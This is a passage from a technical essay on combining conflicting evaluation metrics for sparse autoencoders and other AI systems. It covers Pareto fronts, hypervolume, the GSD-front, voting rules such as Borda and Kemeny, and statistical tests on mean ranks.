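$$x_m \ge y_m \text{ for every metric } m, \quad \text{and } x_m > y_m \text{ for at least one.}$$

The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. Database researchers call it the skyline, and their standard example is a traveller who wants a cheap hotel near the beach. Chen, Hwang and Tsai (2009), in *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples*, describe a search that leaves out every hotel for which another is at least as cheap and at least as close.

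In the invented example, B beats C and D on all five metrics, so it dominates both. A and B don't dominate each other, because A leads on sparsity, the explanation score and probing, while B leads on loss recovered and disentanglement. The Pareto front therefore consists of A and B. This rules out C and D for all users who agree on which direction is better for each metric, but it doesn't help them choose between A and B.

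This result holds under most of the changes that upset the composite indices. Inverting L0 has no effect, since dominance uses only the order of the scores. Adding mean squared error and explained variance, the near-copies that gave B a majority, does not change the front either. Adding a sixth metric with random scores is more of a problem. C or D joins the front if it happens to beat B on that metric, so the front stays at A and B only if B beats both, which happens one time in three.

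Chen and colleagues also describe building a rough ranking from dominance by repeatedly removing the front and finding the front of what remains. In the example, A and B form the top layer. C and D share the next one, because C doesn't dominate D, which leads by 0.01 on probing. But the layers put A above C even though A doesn't dominate C. This order depends on whether B is in the comparison, since nothing dominates A, C or D once B is dropped, and all three then share the top layer.

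A weighted sum with positive weights always picks a member of the front, but some members may not win for any weights. For example, three candidates on the front could score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two metrics. If the weights sum to 1, the balanced candidate always gets 0.4 and one of the others gets at least 0.5, so the balanced candidate never wins. *Analyzing the Effect of Objective Correlation on the Efficient Set of MNK-Landscapes* (2012) counts such cases in artificial optimisation problems. When the correlation between the objectives is 0.9, nearly every member of the front wins for some weights, and the share is smaller when the objectives conflict more. People want to combine metrics when they disagree, and that is when weighted sums are most likely to miss balanced candidates.

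### Sparsity-fidelity curves

Most SAE papers report a front with two axes, L0 and some measure of fidelity. Researchers train several SAEs per method at different sparsity levels and plot each method's results as a curve. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which introduced TopK SAEs. With 32,768 latents, the TopK curve was better than the curves for ReLU and ProLU (another alternative to ReLU) and about level with the Gated SAE curve.

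One SAE per method isn't enough to rank the methods, because two SAEs with different L0 values are usually incomparable. Among the four dictionaries that Ghosh and colleagues trained, BatchTopK recovers 0.990 of the loss at an L0 of 80.8, and Matryoshka recovers 0.987 at 79.6. Neither dominates on these two metrics, but only because Matryoshka has 1.2 fewer active latents.

The usual remedy is to compare methods at equal L0. Researchers set the L0 of TopK SAEs directly, but they control the L0 of ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs only indirectly, through the strength of the sparsity penalty. Gao and colleagues therefore estimated the missing points by drawing straight lines between neighbouring SAEs on logarithmic axes. Suppose method P recovers 0.980 of the loss at an L0 of 50 and 0.988 at 100, while method Q recovers 0.984 at 80. Q's SAE neither dominates nor is dominated by either of P's. Interpolating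 the unrecovered loss this way puts P at about 0.986 for an L0 of 80, ahead of Q. This conclusion goes beyond dominance among the three SAEs because it relies on an SAE that nobody has trained. Two methods' curves can also cross, in which case the better method depends on the L0 the user wants.

The dictionaries also need to be the same size. A wider dictionary offers more directions to choose from at each token, so it reaches a low error more easily. Gao and colleagues therefore consider it unfair to compare error across sizes.

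Training a separate SAE for every point is expensive. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability*, get a whole curve from one dictionary. Their training loss averages the reconstruction error from the strongest latent alone, the strongest two, and so on up to 128:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{j=1}^{128} \|x - \hat{x}_j\|_2^2.$$

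On Gemma-2-2B, with about 65,000 latents, this single SAE matched or beat TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained separately for L0 values of 32, 64 and 128. Its explanation score was almost the same at 128 as at 32, whereas the other SAEs' scores tended to fall as L0 rose. Users of such an SAE can choose a point on the curve after training.

*AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) varies the number of active latents with the input. A linear probe estimates how complex the text is, and the SAE uses more latents for more complex text, for instance 103 for a simple passage and 394 for a difficult one. The usual plot still shows such an SAE as a single point at its average L0, which hides that range.

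### When a better curve belongs to a worse dictionary

Gao and colleagues warned in a 2024 footnote that a better sparsity-fidelity curve isn't always an improvement. For example, an infinitely wide dictionary could have a latent for every possible activation vector, so it would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent per token and reveal nothing about the model's structure. At the time, this looked like a theoretical limit, far from any SAE people trained.

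Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed that the problem also arises in small dictionaries of the right size. They generated activations from 50 known features, of which 11 are active on average, and trained an SAE with an L0 of 5, which had a mean squared error of 2.73. They then built a correct SAE by hand from the true features and restricted it to the same L0. Its error was 4.88, so the correct dictionary looks worse than the trained one on a sparsity-fidelity plot.

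The reason is that an SAE with too few active latents can lower its error by mixing features that tend to occur together. Suppose feature 1 is active with strength 1, feature 0 accompanies it with probability $q$ at the same strength, and the SAE may use only one latent. If the latent writes only feature 1's direction, the average squared error is $q$, because the SAE misses feature 0 whenever it is present. If the latent also writes an amount $c$ of feature 0's direction, the error becomes

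$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2,$$

which is lowest at $c = q$, where it equals $q(1-q)$. With $q = 0.5$, mixing cuts the error from 0.5 to 0.25. For features that rarely occur together, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the latents mix in a negative amount instead. They also proved that when L0 is below the true value, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the reconstruction error, so training moves away from it wherever it starts.

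An L0 above the true value also produced mixed features, though many latents were still correct. If that holds for language models, L0 has a best value, so the plot can't treat one direction on its L0 axis as always better. Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a proxy, the average cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions, which was lowest at the true L0 in their artificial data. On Gemma-2-2B, the L0 chosen this way matches the one with the best sparse probing results, and they conclude that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0. The Gemma evidence is indirect, since no one can check the latents against true features, but it fits the finding of Karvonen and colleagues that probing is often best at moderate L0.

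In the invented example, this weakens the case for placing A on the front. If the right L0 were 60 or more, A's lower L0 would be a disadvantage. A would still lead B on the explanation score and on probing, though only its lead on the explanation score is larger than the noise. One narrow lead is enough to keep a candidate on the front.

### How the front fills up

The front gets less useful as metrics are added, because a candidate needs to do well on only one of them to be hard to dominate. One can calculate the effect exactly when the metrics are independent and have no ties. Let $F_d(n)$ be the expected number of undominated candidates among $n$, with $d$ metrics. Line the candidates up from best to worst on the last metric. Only the candidates ahead of the $i$-th one can dominate it, and one of them does so if it also wins on the other $d-1$ metrics. Since the metrics are independent,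 the $i$-th candidate is a random member of the first $i$ as far as those other metrics go, so its chance of being undominated is $F_{d-1}(i)/i$. Adding up these chances gives

$$F_d(n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{F_{d-1}(i)}{i}, \qquad F_1(n) = 1.$$

With two metrics this is $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1n$. For 200 candidates, about the size of the SAEBench suite, the recursion gives:

| Independent metrics | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
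|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected candidates on the front, out of 200 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 39 | 67 | 150 |

With eight metrics, three quarters of the candidates are on the front. When there are fewer candidates, fewer metrics are enough to put most of them there. Among four random candidates with five independent metrics, the expected front has 3.7 members. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021) reports simulations of ten candidates in which about 30% are undominated with two objectives, 50% with three and more than 90% with six or more.

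A common approximation for the size of the front is $(\log n)^{d-1}/(d-1)!$, but it is accurate only when $n$ is enormous compared with $d$. For 200 candidates and eight metrics, it gives 23 instead of 150. *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) shows that when the number of metrics grows along with the number of candidates, dominance almost disappears once $d$ passes about $2.885 \log n$, which is a little over 15 metrics for 200 candidates. This happens roughly because one candidate beats another on all $d$ metrics with probability $2^{-d}$. 200 candidates form 39,800 ordered pairs, so with 16 metrics the expected number of dominated pairs is only 0.6. Chanin's audit of SAEBench used 34 scores, more than twice the threshold for 200 candidates.

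Real metrics are correlated, though, which can shrink the front a lot. If eight metrics gave only three different rankings, the front of 200 candidates would have about 18 members. *Impacts of Single-objective Landscapes on Multi-objective Optimization* (2026) reports that in its artificial problems, the number of undominated solutions falls steadily as the correlation between objectives rises. The metrics in the invented example fall into two groups whose members mostly agree, so its front has only two candidates.

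Conflicting metrics enlarge the Pareto front. According to Chen and colleagues, the front for two metrics grows with the number of candidates $n$ like $\log n$ if the metrics are roughly independent and like $\sqrt{n}$ if they are negatively related. Going from 200 to 800 candidates would double the front in the negative case but add only one or two members in the independent case. Within one architecture, sparsity and fidelity are about as negatively related as two metrics can be. In Ghosh and colleagues' six ReLU SAEs, every reduction in L0 lowered loss recovered, so all six are on the front.

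Search algorithms have the same difficulty, since an algorithm that keeps only undominated solutions can't choose between solutions when almost all of them are undominated. Corne and Knowles (2009), in *Techniques for Highly Multiobjective Optimisation*, compared several ways of ranking the members of a front on problems with 5 to 20 objectives. Simple variants of average rank usually did best. They wanted a rule to guide an automatic search, so their result doesn't show that average rank matches what a user wants from a single candidate. Average rank is also no longer a partial ranking, because it lets a good position on one metric make up for a bad one on another.

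### Thresholds

A user can often choose from the front by setting a limit on every metric except one, then taking the candidate that does best on the remaining one. Comparing SAEs at equal L0 does this by limiting L0 and maximising fidelity. In the example, a user who wants the lowest L0 gets A if the minimum for loss recovered is 0.95, but B if it is 0.96.

Unlike a weighted sum, this method can reach every member of the front. Requiring at least 0.4 on the first metric and maximising the second picks the balanced (0.4, 0.4) candidate, which no weights could select. The drawback is that a candidate gets no credit for exceeding a threshold and is eliminated even if it only just misses. Candidate A is right at the 0.95 threshold, so a rerun of the evaluation could eliminate it.

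Thresholds suit users who know what their application needs. Other users have to choose a point on the curve another way. For example, *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Bagrow and Bongard, 2026) uses the total number of bits needed to describe the model and its errors to choose among networks with learnable functions on their connections.

### Hypervolume

Hypervolume reduces a whole front to one number, which is convenient for comparing two methods' curves. The analyst picks a reference point $r$ that is worse than the candidates on every metric. Each candidate $x$ covers the box between itself and $r$, and the hypervolume of a set $S$ is the volume that its boxes cover together:

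$$HV(S) = \operatorname{vol}\Big(\bigcup_{x \in S}\ \prod_m\, [r_m, x_m]\Big).$$

If every point on method A's curve is dominated by some point on method B's, then B has the larger hypervolume, so ranking by hypervolume never contradicts dominance. Hypervolume also ranks methods when neither dominates the other, but those rankings depend heavily on the choice of reference point.

Take A and B with only two metrics, L0 and loss recovered. Put the reference L0 at 200, and try two reference values for loss recovered:

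| Reference loss recovered | A alone | B alone | A and B together | Covered only by A | Covered only by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.0 | 12.6 | 13.6 | 1.0 | 5.6 |
| 0 | 152.0 | 138.6 | 157.6 | 19.0 | 5.6 |

B is ahead of A both alone and in what it adds to the pair when the reference is 0.9, but A is ahead on both when the reference is 0. As the reference rises, the lead in what each adds to the pair switches from A to B at 0.67.

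Zero is a very low reference for loss recovered. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, with 16 million latents, had a loss recovered of 98.2% on GPT-4, yet with that SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. Nearly all of the differences that matter are therefore close to 1, which is a reason to set the reference high. If the reference reaches 0.95, however, A covers no area.

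The scale of each axis is another hidden choice. Changing a metric's units doesn't affect the ranking, because it multiplies every hypervolume by the same factor. Replacing L0 with its logarithm can affect the ranking, because it stretches the differences between small L0 values. On a logarithmic axis, the lead changes at a reference of 0.83 instead of 0.67.

For a single candidate, the hypervolume is the product of its distances from the reference point on each metric. Ranking candidates by their individual hypervolumes is therefore the same as ranking them by an equally weighted geometric mean of those distances, and has the same weaknesses. Unlike dominance, hypervolume also changes when a metric is duplicated, so adding a copy of loss recovered counts the same distance twice. Comparing methods by hypervolume favours the one with more SAEs or a wider range of L0, so each method needs the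 same number of SAEs at about the same L0 values.

### The GSD-front

The Pareto front does not account for the size of the gaps between scores, even when that size is meaningful, or for how scores vary across datasets. *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2024; GSD stands for generalized stochastic dominance) uses both kinds of information to get a smaller front without choosing weights.

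The method starts from candidates that have been through the same tests on many datasets. The analyst declares each metric either ordinal or cardinal, which means that differences between its scores are meaningful too. A utility function $u$ turns a candidate's scores on one dataset into one number. It is compatible with the metrics if it meets two conditions:

- Scores that are at least as good on every metric never get a lower utility.
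- A bigger improvement on the cardinal metrics gets at least as big a gain in utility, provided that it is no worse on the ordinal ones.

Candidate X then GSD-dominates Y if its average utility is at least as high for *every* compatible function:

$$\mathbb{E}[u(X)] \ge \mathbb{E}[u(Y)] \quad \text{for all compatible } u.$$

The GSD-front contains the candidates that no rival strictly dominates in this sense. Jansen and colleagues prove that it is never larger than the Pareto front.

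They illustrate the gain with two classifiers tested on four datasets, scored on accuracy and on whether training is fast, medium or slow:

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 2 | 0.75, slow | 0.85, fast | 0.91, fast | 0.96, slow |
| Classifier 3 | 0.99, slow | 0.91, fast | 0.85, fast | 0.75, slow |

Each classifier wins on two datasets, so neither dominates when they are compared dataset by dataset. But if the four datasets are a sample and it doesn't matter which dataset each result came from, the two sets of results are identical except that classifier 3 has a 0.99 where classifier 2 has a 0.96. Every compatible utility function therefore gives classifier 3 the higher average utility, and only classifier 3 is on the GSD-front.

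Jansen and colleagues also compared seven standard classifiers on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public platform for machine-learning results. They treated accuracy as a cardinal metric, and training time and test time as ordinal metrics because times depend on the computer. The Pareto front contained all seven classifiers, while the GSD-front computed from the data contained only random forests, a decision tree and k-nearest neighbours.

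The datasets are only a sample, so that front could be partly due to chance. Jansen and colleagues test whether a classifier belongs on the true front by starting from the hypothesis that at least one rival dominates it. They reject that hypothesis only if they can rule out each rival separately. They tested a support vector machine against the six other classifiers and could rule out four. This result held even if up to seven of the 80 datasets came from an unrelated source. The decision tree was not among the four, and it dominates the support vector machine in the sample. The test therefore supports only the claim that the support vector machine is on the front of the group containing it and those four rivals.

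Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to text in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*. They compared human-written continuations of 50 prompts with continuations sampled from a language model in five ways, using an automatic score as the cardinal metric and two people's ratings as ordinal metrics. They report that the human text was as good as or better than the machine text. They chose the method to avoid arbitrary weights, but their automatic score is a weighted average of perplexity, coherence and diversity, and the method can't remove weights already built into its inputs.

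Using the GSD-front for SAEs would take some work, because it requires every metric for every candidate on each of many shared units, and SAEBench's evaluations use different data from one another. For comparing designs, the units could be layers or language models, with one SAE of each design trained on each unit. With a single table of scores, as in the invented example, the GSD-front is the same as the Pareto front, and A and B both stay on it.

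### Interpretability against capability in whole models

The same kind of plot can compare whole language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models whose weights are mostly zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, leaving about 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero in the sparsest models. They wanted to know how much capability the models lost and how much interpretability they gained.

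Capability is the easy axis, since they use the model's loss at predicting the next token of Python code. For interpretability they had to reduce many measurements to one number:

1. They wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote.
2. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that still reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 0.86. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation.
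3. They counted the circuit's edges, meaning the nonzero weights that connect its parts.
4. They took the geometric mean of the 20 counts.

This combines a threshold with a composite index. The geometric mean suits edge counts better than it suits most SAE scores, because a count has a natural zero. It also stops a few big circuits from dominating the result, since halving the edge count for any one of the 20 tasks lowers the index by 3.4%.

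Making a model of fixed size sparser moved it along the front, with smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger improved the front itself. With the same number of nonzero weights, a larger model had both smaller circuits and better predictions. A sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary dense model of similar capability. That ratio stayed roughly the same at other target losses, so it doesn't depend much on the choice of 0.15. The researchers could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and a November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still lists this as an open problem.

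Circuit size is only a proxy for how well a person can understand the model, as Gao, Rajaram and colleagues acknowledge. They spent about a day of a researcher's time on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. They fully explained the circuit for closing strings, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges, but only partly explained the circuit for a harder task, tracking whether a variable is a set or a string. The search also minimises nodes, while the index counts edges, so a circuit with fewer edges may exist.

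The plot also leaves out compute. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same capability. On capability and circuit size alone, a sparse model dominates an equally capable dense one. Adding compute as a third axis puts both on the front, since neither dominates the other.

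## Voting rules that combine rankings

A Pareto front can contain several dictionaries, such as A and B in the invented example, and a composite index can separate them only by setting exchange rates between metrics. Voting rules treat each metric as a voter and each dictionary as a candidate. They use only the order of the candidates on each metric, so they need neither exchange rates nor rescaled scores. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* recommends this approach for AI systems in general, partly because the evaluator can still decide how much each task counts.

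In the example, sparsity and the explanation score rank the dictionaries A, B, C, D. Probing ranks them A, B, D, C, while loss recovered and disentanglement rank them B, C, D, A. This table shows on how many of the five metrics the dictionary in each row beats the one in each column:

| | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| B | 2 | – | 5 | 5 | 12 |
| C | 2 | 0 | – | 4 | 6 |
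| D | 2 | 0 | 1 | – | 3 |

A beats each rival by 3 to 2, so it is the majority winner. B has the highest total.

### Five rules

Plurality counts first-place rankings. A has three, B has two, and C and D have none. The rule ignores everything below first place, so it ties C with D even though C beats D on four metrics.

A candidate's Borda score is the number of candidates ranked below it, summed over the metrics. This equals its row total in the table, so B gets 12, A 9, C 6 and D 3. With $m$ candidates and $n$ metrics, a candidate with Borda score $b$ has a mean rank of $m - b/n$, which is 1.6 for B and 2.2 for A. Borda treats every step down a ranking as equal, regardless of the gaps between metric scores.

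Copeland's rule scores each candidate by the number of rivals it beats on most metrics minus the number that beat it. Candidate A gets 3, B gets 1, C gets −1 and D gets −3. Winning on 3 of 5 metrics counts as much as winning on all 5.

Minimax ranks candidates only by their worst defeat, and the candidate with the smallest one wins. A candidate's worst defeat is the largest number of metrics that place a rival above it, counting only rivals that beat it overall. A has no defeats, so it wins. B's worst defeat is 3 metrics, against A, and C and D both have a worst defeat of 5, against B.

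Kemeny's rule compares whole rankings. For each possible order of the candidates, it counts one disagreement each time a metric ranks a pair the opposite way, then chooses the order with the fewest disagreements. The order A, B, C, D has seven disagreements, two for each of A's three pairwise wins and one for ranking C over D. Swapping A and B gives eight. The rule uses the margin of each pairwise win but ignores how many places apart a metric puts the two candidates.

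| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Plurality | A, B, then C and D tied |
| Borda | B, A, C, D |
| Copeland | A, B, C, D |
| Minimax | A, B, then C and D tied |
| Kemeny | A, B, C, D |

The rules also differ in how much computation they need. Plurality and Borda need one pass through each ranking. Copeland and minimax compare every pair of candidates, which means 19,900 pairs for 200 candidates. Kemeny's rule is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Trying every order is easy for four candidates, which have 24 possible orders, and feasible for ten, which have 3.6 million, but not for 200, which have close to $10^{375}$.

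Copeland, minimax and Kemeny always elect a majority winner if there is one. In the example, A loses its majority over B once differences within the noise count as ties. The ties on probing also aren't transitive, but Copeland and minimax still work because they need only the result for each pair. Both then tie A with B. Borda, with half a point for each tie, still puts B first, by 12 to 8.5.

### Why Borda and the majority disagree

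A ranks one place above B on three metrics and three places below it on the other two. A majority vote puts A ahead, three metrics to two. A Borda count adds up the places instead. B gains six places on two metrics and loses three on the others, so it leads by three points, 12 to 9.

On loss recovered and disentanglement, A is worse than all three other dictionaries, and the Borda count reflects this while a majority vote doesn't. But the number of places between A and B also depends on how many other dictionaries lie between them. Without C and D, A and B are one place apart on every metric, and A wins the Borda count by 3 to 2. Adding either C or D makes B win by 7 to 6, because B beats the added dictionary on all five metrics and A beats it on only three.

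B beats C and D on every metric, yet including them reverses the order of A and B. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, a central requirement in Arrow's theorem, which the next section covers.

The result also depends on the points scheme. The Dowdall rule gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and 1/4 for fourth, so it puts more weight on high places than Borda does. A and B then tie at 3.5. B wins under a rule that picks the candidate with the fewest last places, because B is never last and A is last twice.

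One advantage of Borda is that if it picks the same winner from two separate groups of metrics, it also picks that winner from all of them together. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* reports a proof that no deterministic rule can guarantee this and also always elect the majority winner. A rule called maximal lotteries avoids the conflict by giving each candidate a probability of winning instead of naming one winner. If there is a majority winner, as in the example, that candidate gets a probability of 1.

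Kemeny's rule has a different justification, which assumes that there is one true ranking and that each metric gives a noisy version of it, more likely than not to order any given pair correctly. Under a standard model of such noise, Kemeny's order is the most likely true ranking. These assumptions suit repeated measurements of one quality better than SAE metrics, which partly measure different things. If one metric measures readability and another measures how well the SAE supports editing, their disagreement may not be noise that adding more metrics would average out.

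If each metric's vote counts in proportion to its weight, the choice between A and B depends on the user's weights, as it does in a composite index. A wins the majority when loss recovered and disentanglement together get less than half of the total weight, and B wins when they get more. In the weighted sum with min-max scaling, A wins only when those two metrics get less than about 22%, so a user who gives them 40% would get B from the weighted sum and A from the vote.

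### Re-ranking language benchmarks

Researchers have tested these rules on far more candidates in language-model benchmarks. Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, proposed replacing the average score with Kemeny's rule. They illustrate the problem with averaging using three systems and six tasks on which lower scores are better. Scores on one task range from 10 to 15, while no other score exceeds 5. That task therefore dominates the average, which ranks first the system that comes last on three of the other tasks.

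Colombo and colleagues compute Borda instead of Kemeny's rule because Kemeny's rule takes so much computation. Borda's order is proven to have at most five times as many disagreements as Kemeny's. In the invented example, Borda's order has eight disagreements and Kemeny's has seven, but the two orders have different winners. Using Borda to approximate Kemeny therefore keeps Borda's sensitivity to the other candidates. Computing Kemeny exactly avoids this problem and is feasible for a shortlist of up to about ten dictionaries.

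Re-ranking the published results of three benchmarks by Borda count instead of by average left the leader unchanged on each. The benchmarks were GLUE (105 systems on nine language-understanding tasks), its harder successor SuperGLUE (24 systems) and the multilingual XTREME (15 systems). The full rankings were also similar, with Kendall correlations of 0.92, 0.91 and 0.82 respectively, although the third-best XTREME system by average came sixth under Borda.

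The results were much less stable on nine datasets for generated text, where Colombo and colleagues had scores for individual examples and, on most datasets, over a dozen automatic metrics. They compared the average with two versions of Borda, one that pools the rankings from all examples and metrics and one that first ranks the systems on each metric and then combines those rankings. The three methods chose three different leaders on eight of the nine datasets. Correlations between the two Borda versions ranged from −0.08 to 0.28, which is surprisingly low for two ways of adding up the same ranks and is a reason for some caution about these figures.

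*VOTE'N'RANK* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) compared eight rules, leaving out Kemeny because of the computation it requires, and counted how many chose a different winner from the average score. Two did on GLUE, which had 30 systems. Seven did on SuperGLUE, which had 22 systems and no majority winner. Three did on VALUE, a video and language benchmark with seven entries.

Much of the change comes from the human baseline. It rose by up to 13 places on GLUE because it was best on several tasks, and the plurality and Dowdall rules reward first places. On SuperGLUE it won under Copeland, plurality and Dowdall. Rofin and colleagues suggest that claims that AI systems had overtaken humans on these benchmarks, common at the time, depended partly on averaging.

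They also measured how often an irrelevant candidate changes the order. They started with two random systems, added the others one at a time, and counted the additions that changed the order of the systems already there. The table gives averages over 50 runs, along with the number of tied systems in the full ranking.

| Rule | Order changes, GLUE | Order changes, SuperGLUE | Tied systems, GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
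| Average score | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1 |
| Copeland | 2.8 | 0.9 | 6 |
| Minimax | 2.9 | 1.1 | 21 |
| Plurality | 5.3 | 2.0 | 25 |
| Borda | 8.0 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Dowdall | 9.1 | 4.2 | 0 |

Under Borda, about eight of the 28 additions on GLUE changed the order, so reversals like the one in the invented example also occur on real data. Minimax and plurality look steadier, but they leave most systems tied, so they are poor at producing a full ranking. Under the average score, adding a system never changes the order of the others, because each system's average depends only on its own scores. This no longer holds if the scores are rescaled using the other candidates.

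Rofin and colleagues also ranked seven language models on accuracy, compute use and social bias. Compute use had four measures for every task, so plain Borda favoured small models that used little compute. To prevent this, they ranked the models within each of the three groups of measures, then combined the group rankings with weights of 0.4 for accuracy and 0.3 each for compute use and bias. ALBERT then came first, though it was best only on bias.

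Grouping metrics can deal with duplicate voters, but the choice of groups can also decide the result. Suppose a user comparing the invented dictionaries puts sparsity, the explanation score and probing in one group and the other two metrics in a second. A ranks first in the first group and B in the second, so A loses its majority and the two tie 1 to 1.

Voting rules often agree when one candidate is clearly ahead. According to *Nash without Numbers* (2026), nine voting rules in earlier work all ranked the agent Rainbow first on a set of Atari games.

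### Missing scores

Colombo and colleagues assume that every system has a score on every task. Rofin and colleagues drop this assumption for Copeland and minimax by skipping a task when either system in a pairwise comparison has no score on it. When they deleted scores at random, Copeland's top seven changed least on GLUE and SuperGLUE, while minimax was the least stable rule on VALUE, where the systems' scores were close.

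*LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) notes that Kemeny's rule also extends naturally to partial rankings, because it can count disagreements only over the pairs that each ranking covers.

Borda needs a complete ranking, so *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) averages over every complete ranking compatible with the known scores. Suppose A has no disentanglement score. The known order is B, C, D, and A could be in any of four places, so A gets the average of 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, which is 1.5. B gets 2.75, because it has 3 points in three of the four cases and 2 points when A is above it. Himmi and colleagues found formulas that give these averages without listing the rankings, which would be impractical for more than about ten systems.

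A's true score on disentanglement is 0 points, so the missing result raises its total from 9 to 10.5. If A's loss recovered result were also missing, A would overtake B by 12 to 11.5. Skipping pairs also helps A, which would then beat B by 3 to 0 instead of 3 to 2. Both methods are fair only if the gaps are unrelated to how well the candidate would have done.

On VALUE, human scores exist for only six of the eleven tasks, and the human baseline is the majority winner because of its results on those six. This is why three rules disagreed with the average there. Without the human baseline, every rule chose the same system. When comparing only a handful of dictionaries, running the missing evaluation is better than combining incomplete scores.

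### Tests on mean ranks

Researchers who average ranks often want to know whether a difference could be due to chance. Demšar, in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommended the Friedman test, which checks whether all the methods could be equally good, followed by tests on pairs of methods. A common choice for the second step, the mean-ranks test, calls two methods different if their mean ranks $\bar R_i$ and $\bar R_j$ over $n$ datasets satisfy

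$$|\bar R_i - \bar R_j| \ge z^* \sqrt{\frac{m(m+1)}{6n}},$$

where $m$ is the number of methods and $z^*$ is a cut-off adjusted for the number of pairs.

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, criticise this test because its result for two methods depends on which other methods are included. In their example, methods P and Q each win on 10 of 20 datasets by the same margin, so comparing them alone shows no difference. Adding three more methods moves their mean ranks 1.5 apart, above the threshold of 1.4, so the test now finds a significant difference between P and Q, although their scores are unchanged.

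Adding methods to a comparison can also hide a real difference. When Benavoli and colleagues simulated two methods that differ, a sign test, which only counts wins, detected the difference 94% of the time. With three much better methods in the comparison, the mean-ranks test detected it less than 5% of the time. The extra methods left the difference in mean ranks unchanged but multiplied the threshold for significance by $\sqrt5$.

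They found the same problem in real results for seven classifiers on 54 datasets. They compared naive Bayes and a variant called hidden naive Bayes alongside each of the ten possible pairs of the other five classifiers. The difference between the two methods was significant with seven of those pairs. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses only the two methods' own scores, so it gave a p-value of 0.0002 every time.

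Benavoli and colleagues also describe how this can mislead unintentionally. A researcher presents a new method along with several weaker variants. Where the new method beats an older rival, the variants often rank between the two and push the rival further down, but where the rival wins, they rank below both. C and D do this for B in the invented example, and papers on SAEs often include such variants. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* notes that two other majority-based rules, ranked pairs and Schulze's method, prevent near-copies of a candidate from changing the result, which Borda, Copeland and Kemeny don't guarantee.

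Benavoli and colleagues recommend the sign test or the Wilcoxon test instead. When the metrics have different units, only the sign test is suitable, because the Wilcoxon test compares the sizes of differences. With five metrics, even a unanimous win gives a two-sided p-value of 0.06, so the sign test couldn't show that B is better than C at the usual 5% level. The test also treats the metrics as a random sample, but someone chose these five for what they measure.

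### Averaging ranks when explanation metrics disagree

The many metrics for explanations of individual predictions also conflict, and researchers commonly average normalised scores over a few of them. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) criticise this practice and propose comparing methods by mean rank instead, which gives the same order as Borda scores. Their benchmark, LATEC, compares 17 methods for showing which parts of an input mattered to a model, using 20 metrics of faithfulness to the model, robustness to small changes in the input, and complexity.

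For each metric, Klein and colleagues combine the scores across models and datasets and then rank the methods. For each criterion, they report the mean, median and standard deviation of each method's ranks. They don't merge the three criteria.

The standard deviation matters because a mean rank near the middle can hide strong disagreement among metrics. On images, a method that displays a model's raw attention weights has a mean rank of 9.4 out of 17 for faithfulness, but it comes first on one of the eleven faithfulness metrics and last on another.

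Klein and colleagues tested whether the metrics agreed on each method's rank more closely than random rankings would. The metrics did so in a large majority of cases for Expected Gradients and two related methods, but in only about 27% of cases for four others, including Occlusion, which hides parts of the input and records how the prediction changes. The test used a 10% significance level, so random rankings would pass it about 10% of the time.

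However, metrics can agree closely and still rank methods badly if they share a flaw. Klein and colleagues suspect such a flaw in the three complexity metrics, which agree almost perfectly on images. All three treat each pixel separately, so they penalise methods that highlight a whole region, which a person may find easier to read. Expected Gradients, which Klein and colleagues recommend as a starting point, came last on all three. Three metrics with the same flaw would outvote two good ones under any rule that gives each metric one vote.

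In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) compared 13 explanation methods on four models that read documents, using 17 metrics and eight datasets. They ranked the methods for each combination of dataset and model and averaged the ranks. They then applied the Friedman test, followed by pairwise Wilcoxon tests, as Benavoli and colleagues advise. Many differences in mean rank were not significant.

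Five of the faithfulness metrics had strong Spearman correlations with one another, and a sixth correlated moderately with the rest, at about 0.5 to 0.65. Three complexity metrics had correlations of 0.54 to 0.66 with one another, while a fourth was nearly uncorrelated with them.

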